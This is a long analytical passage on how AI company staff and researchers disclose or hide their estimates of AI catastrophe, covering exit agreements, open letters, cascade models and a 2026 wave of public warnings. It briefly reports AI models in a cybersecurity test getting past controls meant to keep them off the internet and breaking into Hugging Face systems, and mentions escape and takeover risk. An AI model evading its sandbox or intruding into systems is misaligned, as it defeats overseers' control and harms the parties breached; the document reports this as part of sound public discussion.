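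Policy may not need a reliable number. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay to avoid extinction by AI. With realistic aversion to risk, even a low probability justifies large spending on safety, and if the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build such AI at all. The tournament's experts and superforecasters behaved a little like this planner when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 debates wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance.

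This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor works only if the risk of AI catastrophe is large enough to group with nuclear war rather than alien invasion, and judging that still requires a rough estimate.

The lack of feedback also matters for honesty. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when they could soon be proved wrong. They may sincerely expect the danger to come later. But forecasters who will never be held to their predictions for 2100 have less reason to resist whatever figure their friends find reasonable.

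## What it cost company staff to speak openly, 2023 to 2025

The tournament's forecasters had little to lose by naming a high probability. Staff at AI companies may risk their salaries, shares and relationships with colleagues, and some of them build the systems they consider dangerous. An engineer who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent can hide this from the public in several ways, and each misleads people differently.

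| What she does | Example | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Gives talks about her research and never mentions extinction | She isn't worried |
| Softens her wording | Calls for care over "tail risks", or talks only about terrorists misusing AI | She thinks the danger is small, or worries mainly about something else |
| Evades a direct question | Answers "I don't know" | She has no view |
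| Gives a false number | Says "about 5 per cent" | Her estimate is 5 per cent |

Only the last of these puts a false p(doom) on record. Silence can still make the average published estimate too low, but only if worried employees stay quiet more often than unworried ones.

### One sentence and no number

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other staff at those companies signed too. The organisers wrote in a short preface that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted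 to show how many experts shared that concern.

A joint statement helps because nobody has to go first. Suppose 50 researchers would each speak publicly about extinction only if at least 20 others did too. Nobody starts, so all 50 stay silent. If an organiser collects their signatures privately and publishes them together, all 50 speak on the same day. An outsider might think that alarm had suddenly spread, though no one had changed their mind.

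The statement was also easier to sign because it gave no probability. Someone who put the risk at 2 per cent and someone who put it at 60 could both sign, and neither had to defend a figure or define "doom". The statement did not commit anyone to a remedy, so Altman and Amodei could sign it and go on building AI. Once Altman had signed, an OpenAI researcher who mentioned extinction in public was only repeating what the chief executive had endorsed.

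The same features make a signature poor evidence of anyone's private estimate. Some critics go further and suspect that AI executives talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. If such talk were simply good advertising, more heads of the older technology giants should have tried it, since they also had AI to sell. Instead, they typically said that its risks were manageable.

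### The accusation of lying

Later in 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of concealing its beliefs. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they say they had often heard people reason in private that stopping progress towards AGI would be good but was infeasible, so they would support something feasible instead. By Leahy and Alfour's account, these people believed that saying anything that sounded extreme would make others take them less seriously on the feasible proposal, so they chose to be tactical while avoiding outright lies.

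Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably leaves other people with false beliefs. They write that many people in the community privately think a saner world would already have stopped and that, without a stop, there is more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. They add that many AI company leaders privately agree about stopping. Their evidence is many conversations with people they don't name, so nobody else can check what those people said or how many gave a probability.

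Leahy and Alfour did name Paul Christiano, whose silence they called the loudest. He had worked on responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises extra safeguards, or a pause, once its models reach set levels of danger. They thought companies were using these policies to make continued development look safe. Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views and often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. The estimates he had published earlier that year support him, since they were well above the 10 per cent that people were supposedly hiding. He had not, however, called for an immediate halt.

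A second critic doubted that "many people" held the belief in question, since several of those under attack thought that policies short of a halt could bring the risk below 10 per cent. This critic also found it unclear whether "if we don't" meant failing to stop today or never stopping, and thought few people had considered the second case. A third said people had been fairly open about the danger, since the company heads had signed the May statement and Amodei had given a p(doom) in public. In this critic's view, Leahy and Alfour were really asking for public support for a particular policy.

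Readers also disputed the word "lying". One compared the accused to someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. Another, who took iron supplements once a week, said that not mentioning this left people with a false belief but did not seriously deceive them. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, cites a reader who noted that witnesses must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which suggests that ordinary honesty does not require it. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had moved to Washington agreed that people who hold back their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. But she thought the talk of lies and cowardice was wrong, and had grown more sympathetic to people who deal with government.

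The most detailed report of softened wording concerns policy staff, not company employees. It comes from a commenter who had talked to a number of people in policy jobs while assessing grants. The commenter guessed that many of them feared an AI takeover more than AI-designed bioweapons, but talked to officials about bioweapons because that concern was easier to defend. They also worried that if a newcomer presented a proposal badly, officials might dismiss the next group that brought a similar one, so established advocates have a reason to want everybody to sound alike. At least one person the commenter spoke to disagreed, and did not want a new advocacy group to match its message to that of the person's own organisation. The commenter had only a second-hand story about the consequences of speaking plainly, in which someone in Washington lost standing after admitting to fears about superintelligence.

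Some people defend such reticence by saying that these advocates would answer honestly if anyone asked them directly. A US senator did ask Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed. He said he didn't know and called it a difficult question, then turned to testing standards and the supply of computing power. One commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's real view, while another considered it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Without knowing his private estimate, nobody else can tell whether he was avoiding the question or was really unsure.

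### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, what staff risked by speaking openly was mostly guesswork. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, meaning shares in the company's value that they had already earned. For many, this equity was worth millions of dollars.

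Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

The secrecy of OpenAI's agreements mattered as much as the money. Suppose half of the people who leave a company are critical of it, and four in five critics would say so if they were free to. An outsider who assumes that former employees are free to speak will put the chance that a silent one is a critic at 17 per cent. If a hidden agreement keeps everyone quiet, the chance is still 50 per cent. Outsiders could not correct for this at OpenAI until they learned of the agreements.

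Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the agreement bound both sides.

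OpenAI's assurance that it would not cancel vested equity did not rule out excluding critics from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell them only in sales that the company arranged. US senators asked whether OpenAI would give up any power to exclude its critics from those sales, but the company repeated its assurance without answering the question. An observer who followed the exchange thought that OpenAI would never exclude anyone, because it would look so bad, but that the vagueness kept former staff a little afraid.

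These terms restricted criticism of OpenAI, not statements of p(doom). A former employee could probably have given an estimate of 30 per cent safely, but would have taken a risk by citing the company's carelessness as the reason. The agreements therefore suppressed the reasons for estimates more than the estimates themselves, although the reasons are more useful to a listener.

Leaving OpenAI seems to have changed what Kokotajlo could say about the company much more than it changed the probability he gave for an AI catastrophe. In June 2024 he told the *New York Times* that there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Before he joined OpenAI, people had quoted his estimate as 65 per cent, though the two figures may not refer to exactly the same outcome.

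### The right to warn

The agreements came to light as OpenAI's safety staff were leaving. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. An article in Lawfare argued that if the two men had merely decided their safety work was obsolete, they could have moved to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable, perhaps without leaving the company. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary, adds that OpenAI had recruited people to the team partly by promising 20 per cent of its computing power, and then broke the promise. OpenAI told the senators that it was still keeping the promise and that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company.

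On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to support a culture of open criticism. They said that losing control of AI could result in human extinction, but gave no probability.

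Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The other two had left OpenAI. The seven who gave their names were five former OpenAI employees, one former Google DeepMind employee, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. Four of the five current employees were therefore anonymous, compared with 24 per cent of those who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition in 2026. Five people are too few for a precise comparison. The two documents also differed in that the letter criticised the signatories' employers, whereas senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the petition.

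### Soares's case for courage

The 2024 letter dealt with formal threats. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025), Nate Soares argues that people also hold back when nobody has threatened them. He describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

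In replies to readers of *A case for courage*, Soares objects when people who believe the danger is substantial say, for example, that companies create risk "in some unlikely but extreme cases", or that even a very small chance deserves attention. He would prefer them to say "I'm not talking about a tiny risk". He also suggests that people who put the risk near 90 per cent become hesitant because they don't want to look overconfident to colleagues who put it near 25.

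Buck Shlegeris doubted that this last effect was large, because he knew nobody who spoke weakly to officials for that reason. Another participant replied that very few people speak with full conviction when the stakes feel high. A third admitted they had been more cautious in public than they now wished, partly because others had advised caution.

Most of Soares's evidence concerns how audiences react to blunt claims. He and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed out of the blue replied, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise suggests that plain speaking may harm speakers less than people fear, at least for people writing a book, but it doesn't show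 how many people hold a higher p(doom) than they state.

Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. This does suggest hidden belief, though among politicians rather than company staff. Soares reports the objection that politicians tell people what they want to hear. If they did so here, their private praise was insincere.

Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. Soares had wanted the bill to mention extinction much more explicitly. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that a milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken a bill about survival for ordinary regulation. He accepts that the veto could not show which of them was right.

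Soares suspects that people mistake their own discomfort about saying something for evidence that it would be badly received. If he is right, they are staying silent to avoid a largely imaginary penalty. This claim underlies these disputes and would be worth testing.

### The dispute over a public stance

Later in 2025, two writers on LessWrong addressed AI company employees who think the race to build superintelligence is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban, but who stay in the hope of making things slightly safer. They argued that these employees should say publicly that they would support an agreement to stop, and that those with influence should also press their employers to promise that nobody will suffer for saying so.

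The writers compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so anyone who doubts the others will settle for a rabbit. Similarly, an AI company has little reason to prepare for a joint halt while everyone thinks the others oppose one. Employees who say "I would stop if the others did" make a joint halt more credible without having to slow their own work in the meantime. The writers also warn that if these employees stay silent, outsiders can't distinguish them from people who took the job for money or status.

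A dialogue based on many private conversations illustrates what staff risk by speaking openly. The friend in it says that the demand doesn't account for "how much face I'd lose with my colleagues", and later that speaking out might lead to dismissal. The dialogue is a reconstruction by the people making the argument, but it distinguishes fear of the employer from fear of colleagues.

Nanda had signed the 2024 letter by name but declined to take the stance, first because he disagreed with it. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and likely to go wrong in practice, and he did not think alignment was so difficult that every other plan was doomed. He asked readers to remember that people might stay silent because they disagree, not just because they are corrupt.

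Nanda also described how a large company controls what its staff say to the media. Employees need permission to appear on podcasts or talk to journalists, and someone who causes an embarrassing headline will probably not get it again. Communications departments often insist on approving the edit, and podcast hosts have their own reason to avoid annoying the company, because they want to interview other employees later. Nanda did not expect a company to fire someone for a single remark, but thought it might fire someone who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions.

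Employees can make headlines less likely by using jargon, such as saying that a model might "self-exfiltrate" rather than escape from the data centre. Nanda said that he tries to say only true things and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He conceded that people who assume he is saying everything he thinks may draw some wrong conclusions, and he regarded this as a real drawback that was worth accepting.

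He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them, which he thought had already happened to some extent. He preferred internal memos and company chat channels, where colleagues would see an argument without the press seeing it.

Soares agreed that a brave attempt to change opinion inside a company might do more good than a public statement by a little-known researcher. But he thought that cheerful podcast interviews leave the public believing that scientists have the danger under control. He suggested that researchers add a friendly aside at the start or end of an interview, saying that the situation is crazy and that it would be better if everyone stopped. If a company withdrew permission over that, he said, a researcher should challenge the decision, since it might just be bureaucratic habit, and consider leaving if the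 company stood by it.

They also disagreed about whether a small number of employees could make a difference. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, made such a statement, and he doubted politicians would notice, since they had already heard the same from Hinton. Soares thought even 12 respected people in one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Elected officials had told him they noticed when companies warned of danger but never asked to be stopped.

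A former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind said that while at OpenAI he had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight he could often find nothing concrete that he should have been afraid of. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at the company, he was scared of doing something that might get him fired. He had come to think that people worry about bad publicity as a herd, with almost everyone watching everyone else and very few acting on their own beliefs. This is close to a reputational cascade, though the evidence is one person's memory.

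Several current employees then gave their views in the discussion. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed very bad. A colleague disagreed with much of the post but supported his freedom to speak. Someone who worked on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach "incredibly reckless" and thought a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the present course. This person often said such things inside the company and felt that it did them little harm socially, but expected other companies to be less tolerant.

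Another OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were "tiny". He expected that it would take a long time to arrive and that people would respond as the danger became clear. He was happy to accelerate AI and opposed a pause. These statements suggest that at least some of the differences in what employees say reflect what they believe.

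Support for a ban is also a poor guide to p(doom). One contributor to safety research supported a ban although their estimate was not very high, because it "doesn't need to be very high to be Too High". Another participant signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause but later thought it premature, since an early call might use up political support that would do more good once the evidence was stronger. Someone who stays silent about a ban could therefore hold almost any private estimate.

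The writers wanted their community to praise employees who spoke out and to be deeply suspicious of the motives of those who did not. Some participants objected to this way of persuading people. One called it a threat, and another predicted that it would eventually push people into statements more extreme than their beliefs. The writers answered that withholding respect is not a threat, just as people can think less of a guest who takes all the pizza at a conference without threatening him. But disapproval from peers drives reputational cascades, and here it would add to the pressure towards high estimates that some members of the community already report.

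People also stay quiet for reasons other than their employer. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a later statement for safety researchers, most of them outside the leading companies. Some who agreed with it still declined to sign.

### What company staff believe

If many employees were hiding high estimates, their colleagues might be expected to notice. In a discussion of *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Gao guessed that "the vast majority" of OpenAI staff did not regard existential risk from AGI as serious, and that probably a majority did not truly take AGI itself seriously. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, likewise said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Fortune, 2026).

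One reader wondered whether a taboo stopped colleagues from discussing such a large disagreement. Gao thought the silence could be explained without one. He said that for most people a job is just a job, and he doubted that the average Amazon employee had strong opinions about delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size each year he had been there, so newcomers brought the cultures of their old employers with them. He didn't think people generally got fired for caring about existential risk. The only arguable case he knew of was Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and its circumstances were complicated.

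Gao put more weight on selection. Many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a great deal often become stressed and leave. Suppose eight equally qualified researchers put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent, an average of about 15. If only those at 10 per cent or below are willing to work at the company, the average among its staff is under 5, even if they all state their estimates honestly.

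Gao's guess about his colleagues could be wrong, as the Princeton students were wrong about their peers. Worried people may have kept quiet around him too. But he was openly worried, which should have made him one of the easier people at OpenAI to confide in.

The writer Jasmine Sun talked off the record with researchers at the leading AI companies, for about an hour each, to learn what they say in private. Some were friends and others were strangers. In June 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a 10 per cent chance of AI "killing everybody or something like that" was "not an uncommon belief" among them. She has not said how many people she asked or how many gave that figure.

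Her interviewees' reasons for carrying on make it hard to infer anyone's p(doom) from where they work. Many hoped for cures and abundance that would justify the risk. Others thought somebody would build the technology anyway, or wanted a financial stake before AI made human labour worthless.

Sun also reported that "doomer" had become a very low-status label in Silicon Valley, but mostly among investors and start-ups. It carries less stigma inside the leading companies, because many people there hold such views. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her, warnings from pioneers such as Hinton have helped protect technical safety work from the stigma. Sun thinks the label does the most harm by discouraging young people from going into safety at all, which would be another selection effect, though one caused by social pressure.

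Sun's account and Gao's can both be right. If only 15 per cent of staff put the risk at 10 per cent or more, a journalist who interviewed 20 of them at random would still have an 82 per cent chance of meeting at least two who did, and might well call the belief "not uncommon". Sun also talked to people at several companies, including Anthropic, where, according to Coxon, staff understand the risks well.

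Even the figure she heard off the record was no higher than the estimates Amodei had given under his own name while running one of the companies.

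## The wave of public estimates in September 2026

Sun's interviewees spoke to her off the record. In September 2026 other researchers from the leading AI companies began to say similar things under their own names.

### Who spoke and who gave a number

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train new models on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that can improve itself. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he said he heard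 the same people express fear privately.

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, going by the times in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He worried that AI would start to improve itself sooner than expected.

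Others joined in over the following day, and some later. On 29 September Reuters reported on video testimonials that Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, had collected from current and former staff at AI companies. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

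| Person | Position in September 2026 | Probability given | Earlier public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | None | None known |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% for extinction within ten years | About 80% for existential risk |
| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | None | None known |
| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | None | None known |
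| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic | None | None known |
| Drake Thomas | Works on safety at Anthropic | None | None known |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Said he did not know | None known |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment engineer at OpenAI | None; "anybody's guess" | None known |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% for extinction | Signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter |
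| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | None | Criticised the standard takeover story |
| Jonathan Richard Schwarz | Formerly at Google DeepMind | None | None known |
| Paul Christiano | Joined OpenAI's board that week | None; "meaningful risk" of losing control | 22% for an AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of a non-profit, formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind | None | 50% if someone creates superintelligence |

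Only two of these thirteen people gave a percentage. Both gave a lower bound, and both had spoken publicly about extinction before. The list is incomplete. CNN found that dozens of people in the industry had backed Coxon, some with even more dire predictions (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)).

When Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's, which gave a percentage, had about 40 million views. Wolfe's reply to Hubinger, in which he wrote "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction", had about 500,000. Hubinger was more senior and replied sooner, so the percentage wasn't the only reason for the difference. But anyone who wants a warning to be heard could reasonably conclude that including a percentage helps.

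Journalists counted some people as warning of extinction who had said something narrower. Turner wrote that "many researchers believe" they are building something that could kill everyone. That is a statement about his colleagues, and it is compatible with his own earlier criticism of the takeover story. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher's resignation goes viral, seven AI experts warn in four days: could AI wipe out humanity?") includes Schwarz among its seven insiders, but his stated reason for leaving DeepMind was that AI companies concentrate too much power.

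### The threshold model

Others had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety for "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

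In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how very similar situations can lead to such different results, using a model in which each person acts once enough others have acted. Kuran later used the same idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them.

Suppose ten researchers at a company all think extinction is a serious possibility, but they differ in how many colleagues must speak publicly before they will. The first will speak without waiting for anyone, the second needs one colleague to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first researcher speaks, the second does too, their two statements are enough for the third, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

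If the researcher who needed one colleague to speak first needs two instead, the boldest still speaks, but the other nine stay silent. Although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and nobody's p(doom) has changed, a reporter would describe a staff revolt at the first company and a lone malcontent at the second.

This is why such surges are hard to foresee. An anonymous poll of p(doom) would give identical results for both groups, so a forecaster would also have to know everyone's threshold. People who are hiding a view seldom say what would lead them to reveal it, and they may not know themselves. Earlier episodes are a poor guide too, because in a group where only one person spoke last time, a change in one person's threshold may be enough to get everyone to speak.

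Publicity can restart a stalled group. Suppose a newspaper makes the boldest researcher so conspicuous that colleagues count that researcher's statement as two. The two people who were waiting for two others now speak. That brings the count to four, which is enough for those waiting for three or four, and soon all ten have spoken. An alarming incident that lowered everyone's threshold by one would have the same effect. An observer who saw only the ten statements couldn't tell whether publicity or new evidence had prompted them.

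### Publicity and a receptive audience

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, notes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that Coxon had coordinated an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups in advance to spread the word, but he offers no proof. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, whether by coincidence or design.

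Lambert thinks this was ordinary, opportunistic media work rather than a political campaign. He argues that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread. The arrangement helps explain when the story broke and why it spread quickly at first. It doesn't explain why current staff agreed with Coxon, unless they had planned their replies with him, and Lambert gives no evidence that they had.

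The public had also become more receptive. Lichtenberg reports that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in one poll opposed building them rapidly. People already angry about electricity bills had a reason to share a warning about the companies responsible. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

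The threshold model seems to fit this audience better than it fits the staff. Hubinger had already given a much higher figure for a broader outcome, Christiano and Irving had published estimates, and Nanda had signed a letter about extinction two years earlier, so none of them needed Coxon to go first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that by September the petition on slowing automated AI research had drawn more than 1,300 signatures from AI company staff. That was already enough for anyone who was waiting for a few hundred colleagues to express concern.

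Wang, Thomas, Benton and Wolfe are more likely to have been prompted by others to speak. Zeteo asked why they and the rest had taken so long, and assumed that they had been holding their fears in. They may have been, or they may have said the same things for years to anyone who asked, without a journalist quoting them.

### Recent incidents as shared evidence

Researchers had new evidence to react to. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents that month and a fourth in the week Coxon resigned. Coxon told *Wired* that events like the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him to speak, though he thought the problem was broader (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

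Two senior people at OpenAI spoke before Coxon did, which is the best sign that staff were responding to events and not just to him. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure". Pachocki and Clark could still have influenced each other.

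Clark is also the clearest example of someone who said they had changed their mind. If shared evidence explained the whole wave, private estimates should have risen by about as much as the news warranted. No one has shown that they did.

The incidents can be interpreted in more than one way. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more achievable place to start. Anthropic first described its own incidents mainly as operational failures, because staff had left test systems connected to the internet, but in September it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Well-informed people could therefore draw different conclusions about extinction from the same events, which is a reason not to expect shared evidence alone to produce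 a single estimate.

Staff also had a reason to speak out that September even if their estimates had not changed. Several told CNN that they expected to lose influence as AI learned to do their jobs. One researcher who had recently left a leading company said that companies would be able to replace many of their staff with models, which would weaken the bargaining power of those who remained. Someone whose p(doom) had stayed at 20 per cent might have spoken then because they expected nobody to care about their opinion two years later.

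### Whether senior people soften what they fear

Coxon's claim about executives is first-hand testimony that their private beliefs differ from their stated ones. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that nobody can verify the claim independently. He named no one, and he didn't say what probabilities he had heard in private.

Other accounts give it some support. Irving, who had already published his own estimate, told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which implies that the field had not always been direct. Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, senior employees, who speak to the press most often, also have the most concern to understate.

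However, Coxon also acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo. Amodei, for example, had already given 25 per cent on the record. Coxon's two remarks are consistent if executives soften their tone more than their numbers. An executive can say "25 per cent" calmly in public, between remarks about curing cancer, and leave listeners far less alarmed than the executive sounds in private. A list of stated figures would not reveal this softening, because the executive would still be giving their real p(doom).

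Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" and his earlier 80 per cent cover different outcomes, so the difference between them doesn't show that he had softened his view.

The statements are more useful as evidence of what staff think their colleagues believe. Coxon, Marks, Wang and Turner all wrote about the views of AI researchers in general, and the former employee told CNN that a majority of people in Silicon Valley's AI community would say there is "some chance" of AI killing everyone. But people can be badly wrong about their peers, and "some chance" could mean 1 per cent. Gao's guess about his colleagues at OpenAI had also been in the opposite direction.

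The statements by Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Turner are therefore weaker evidence of danger than five independent reports would be. All five said that AI researchers are afraid, and their agreement makes that more credible, but they offered much less evidence about whether the fear is justified. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News likewise said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company (Fortune (2026)). Without reasons to examine, the public could infer the danger only from the number and standing of the people who were worried, and this kind of inference can start an informational cascade.

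At the time, Lichtenberg applied Kuran and Sunstein's concept of an availability cascade to the episode and concluded that the size of Coxon's audience was no reason to find him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

### The silence of people who disagreed

Most of the current staff who spoke work on safety or alignment, so selection accounts for much of their agreement. Coxon, who trained models, is an exception. The people who compiled the statements were also selective. Zeteo was collecting experts who warned that AI could kill everyone, so it would not have included a post by someone who thought Hubinger was wrong.

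Public posts can give a false impression of what a group believes, even when every post is honest, if people with one view are more likely to stay silent. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff share Coxon's fears. After his post, 5 per cent of those 200 write in support, and one in 400 of the other 800 writes to disagree. A reader sees ten posts in support and two against, and concludes that most of the staff are frightened, when only a fifth are.

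People who thought the risk was tiny had several reasons to say nothing. Some would have had no interest in the argument. Others may not have wanted to contradict a colleague who had just given up his job. Still others may not have wanted to tell an angry public that all was well while earning a salary from building AI. This last motive is reputational, and it would push stated estimates up by keeping low ones private. It is plausible, but nobody has asked these people why they were silent.

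In the 2025 debate on LessWrong, at least one OpenAI employee called the odds "tiny". Lambert, who doesn't work at either company, wrote two days after Coxon's post that a substantial group of staff at the leading companies held views similar to his, but he wasn't sure they were a majority.

### Coxon's shares and the charge of marketing

Many people read Hubinger's post as a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful, while others thought it was a public relations blunder (Axios). Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. VandeHei and Allen also report a related accusation that AI companies exaggerate the danger to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

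Coxon had anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of the shares in their pay, and he left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

Giving up the shares is good evidence of sincerity, because someone only pretending to be afraid could have waited two months. But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of recklessness. Someone might also give up money for fame, but Coxon had no reason to expect much fame, since Sharma's warning seven months earlier had reached an audience about a hundredth the size. Huxiu observes that leaving a company entitles someone to a hearing but doesn't prove that their judgement is correct.

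His sacrifice is also weak evidence about colleagues who kept both their jobs and their shares. Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of humanity surviving, and that staff were scared, not engaged in elaborate marketing. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the sale of shares made them rich. The question is less damaging than it looks, since Thomas was describing a trade nobody had offered him. But it is fair to treat a promise as weaker evidence than a loss someone has already accepted.

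The stronger reply to the marketing charge is what people had said before there was anything to sell. Axios points out that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given similar estimates for years. Hubinger had also given an estimate of 80 per cent before his viral post. His message would also have made poor advertising, because it told potential investors that his employer had no plan for controlling the product it was racing to build. Marks and Wang said they were writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic had published no response by the morning after Coxon's post, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

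VandeHei and Allen add that they had talked to dozens of people inside these companies for months and found them increasingly spooked. That supports the view that the public estimates are sincere, although staff who say things for effect in public might well do the same with reporters.

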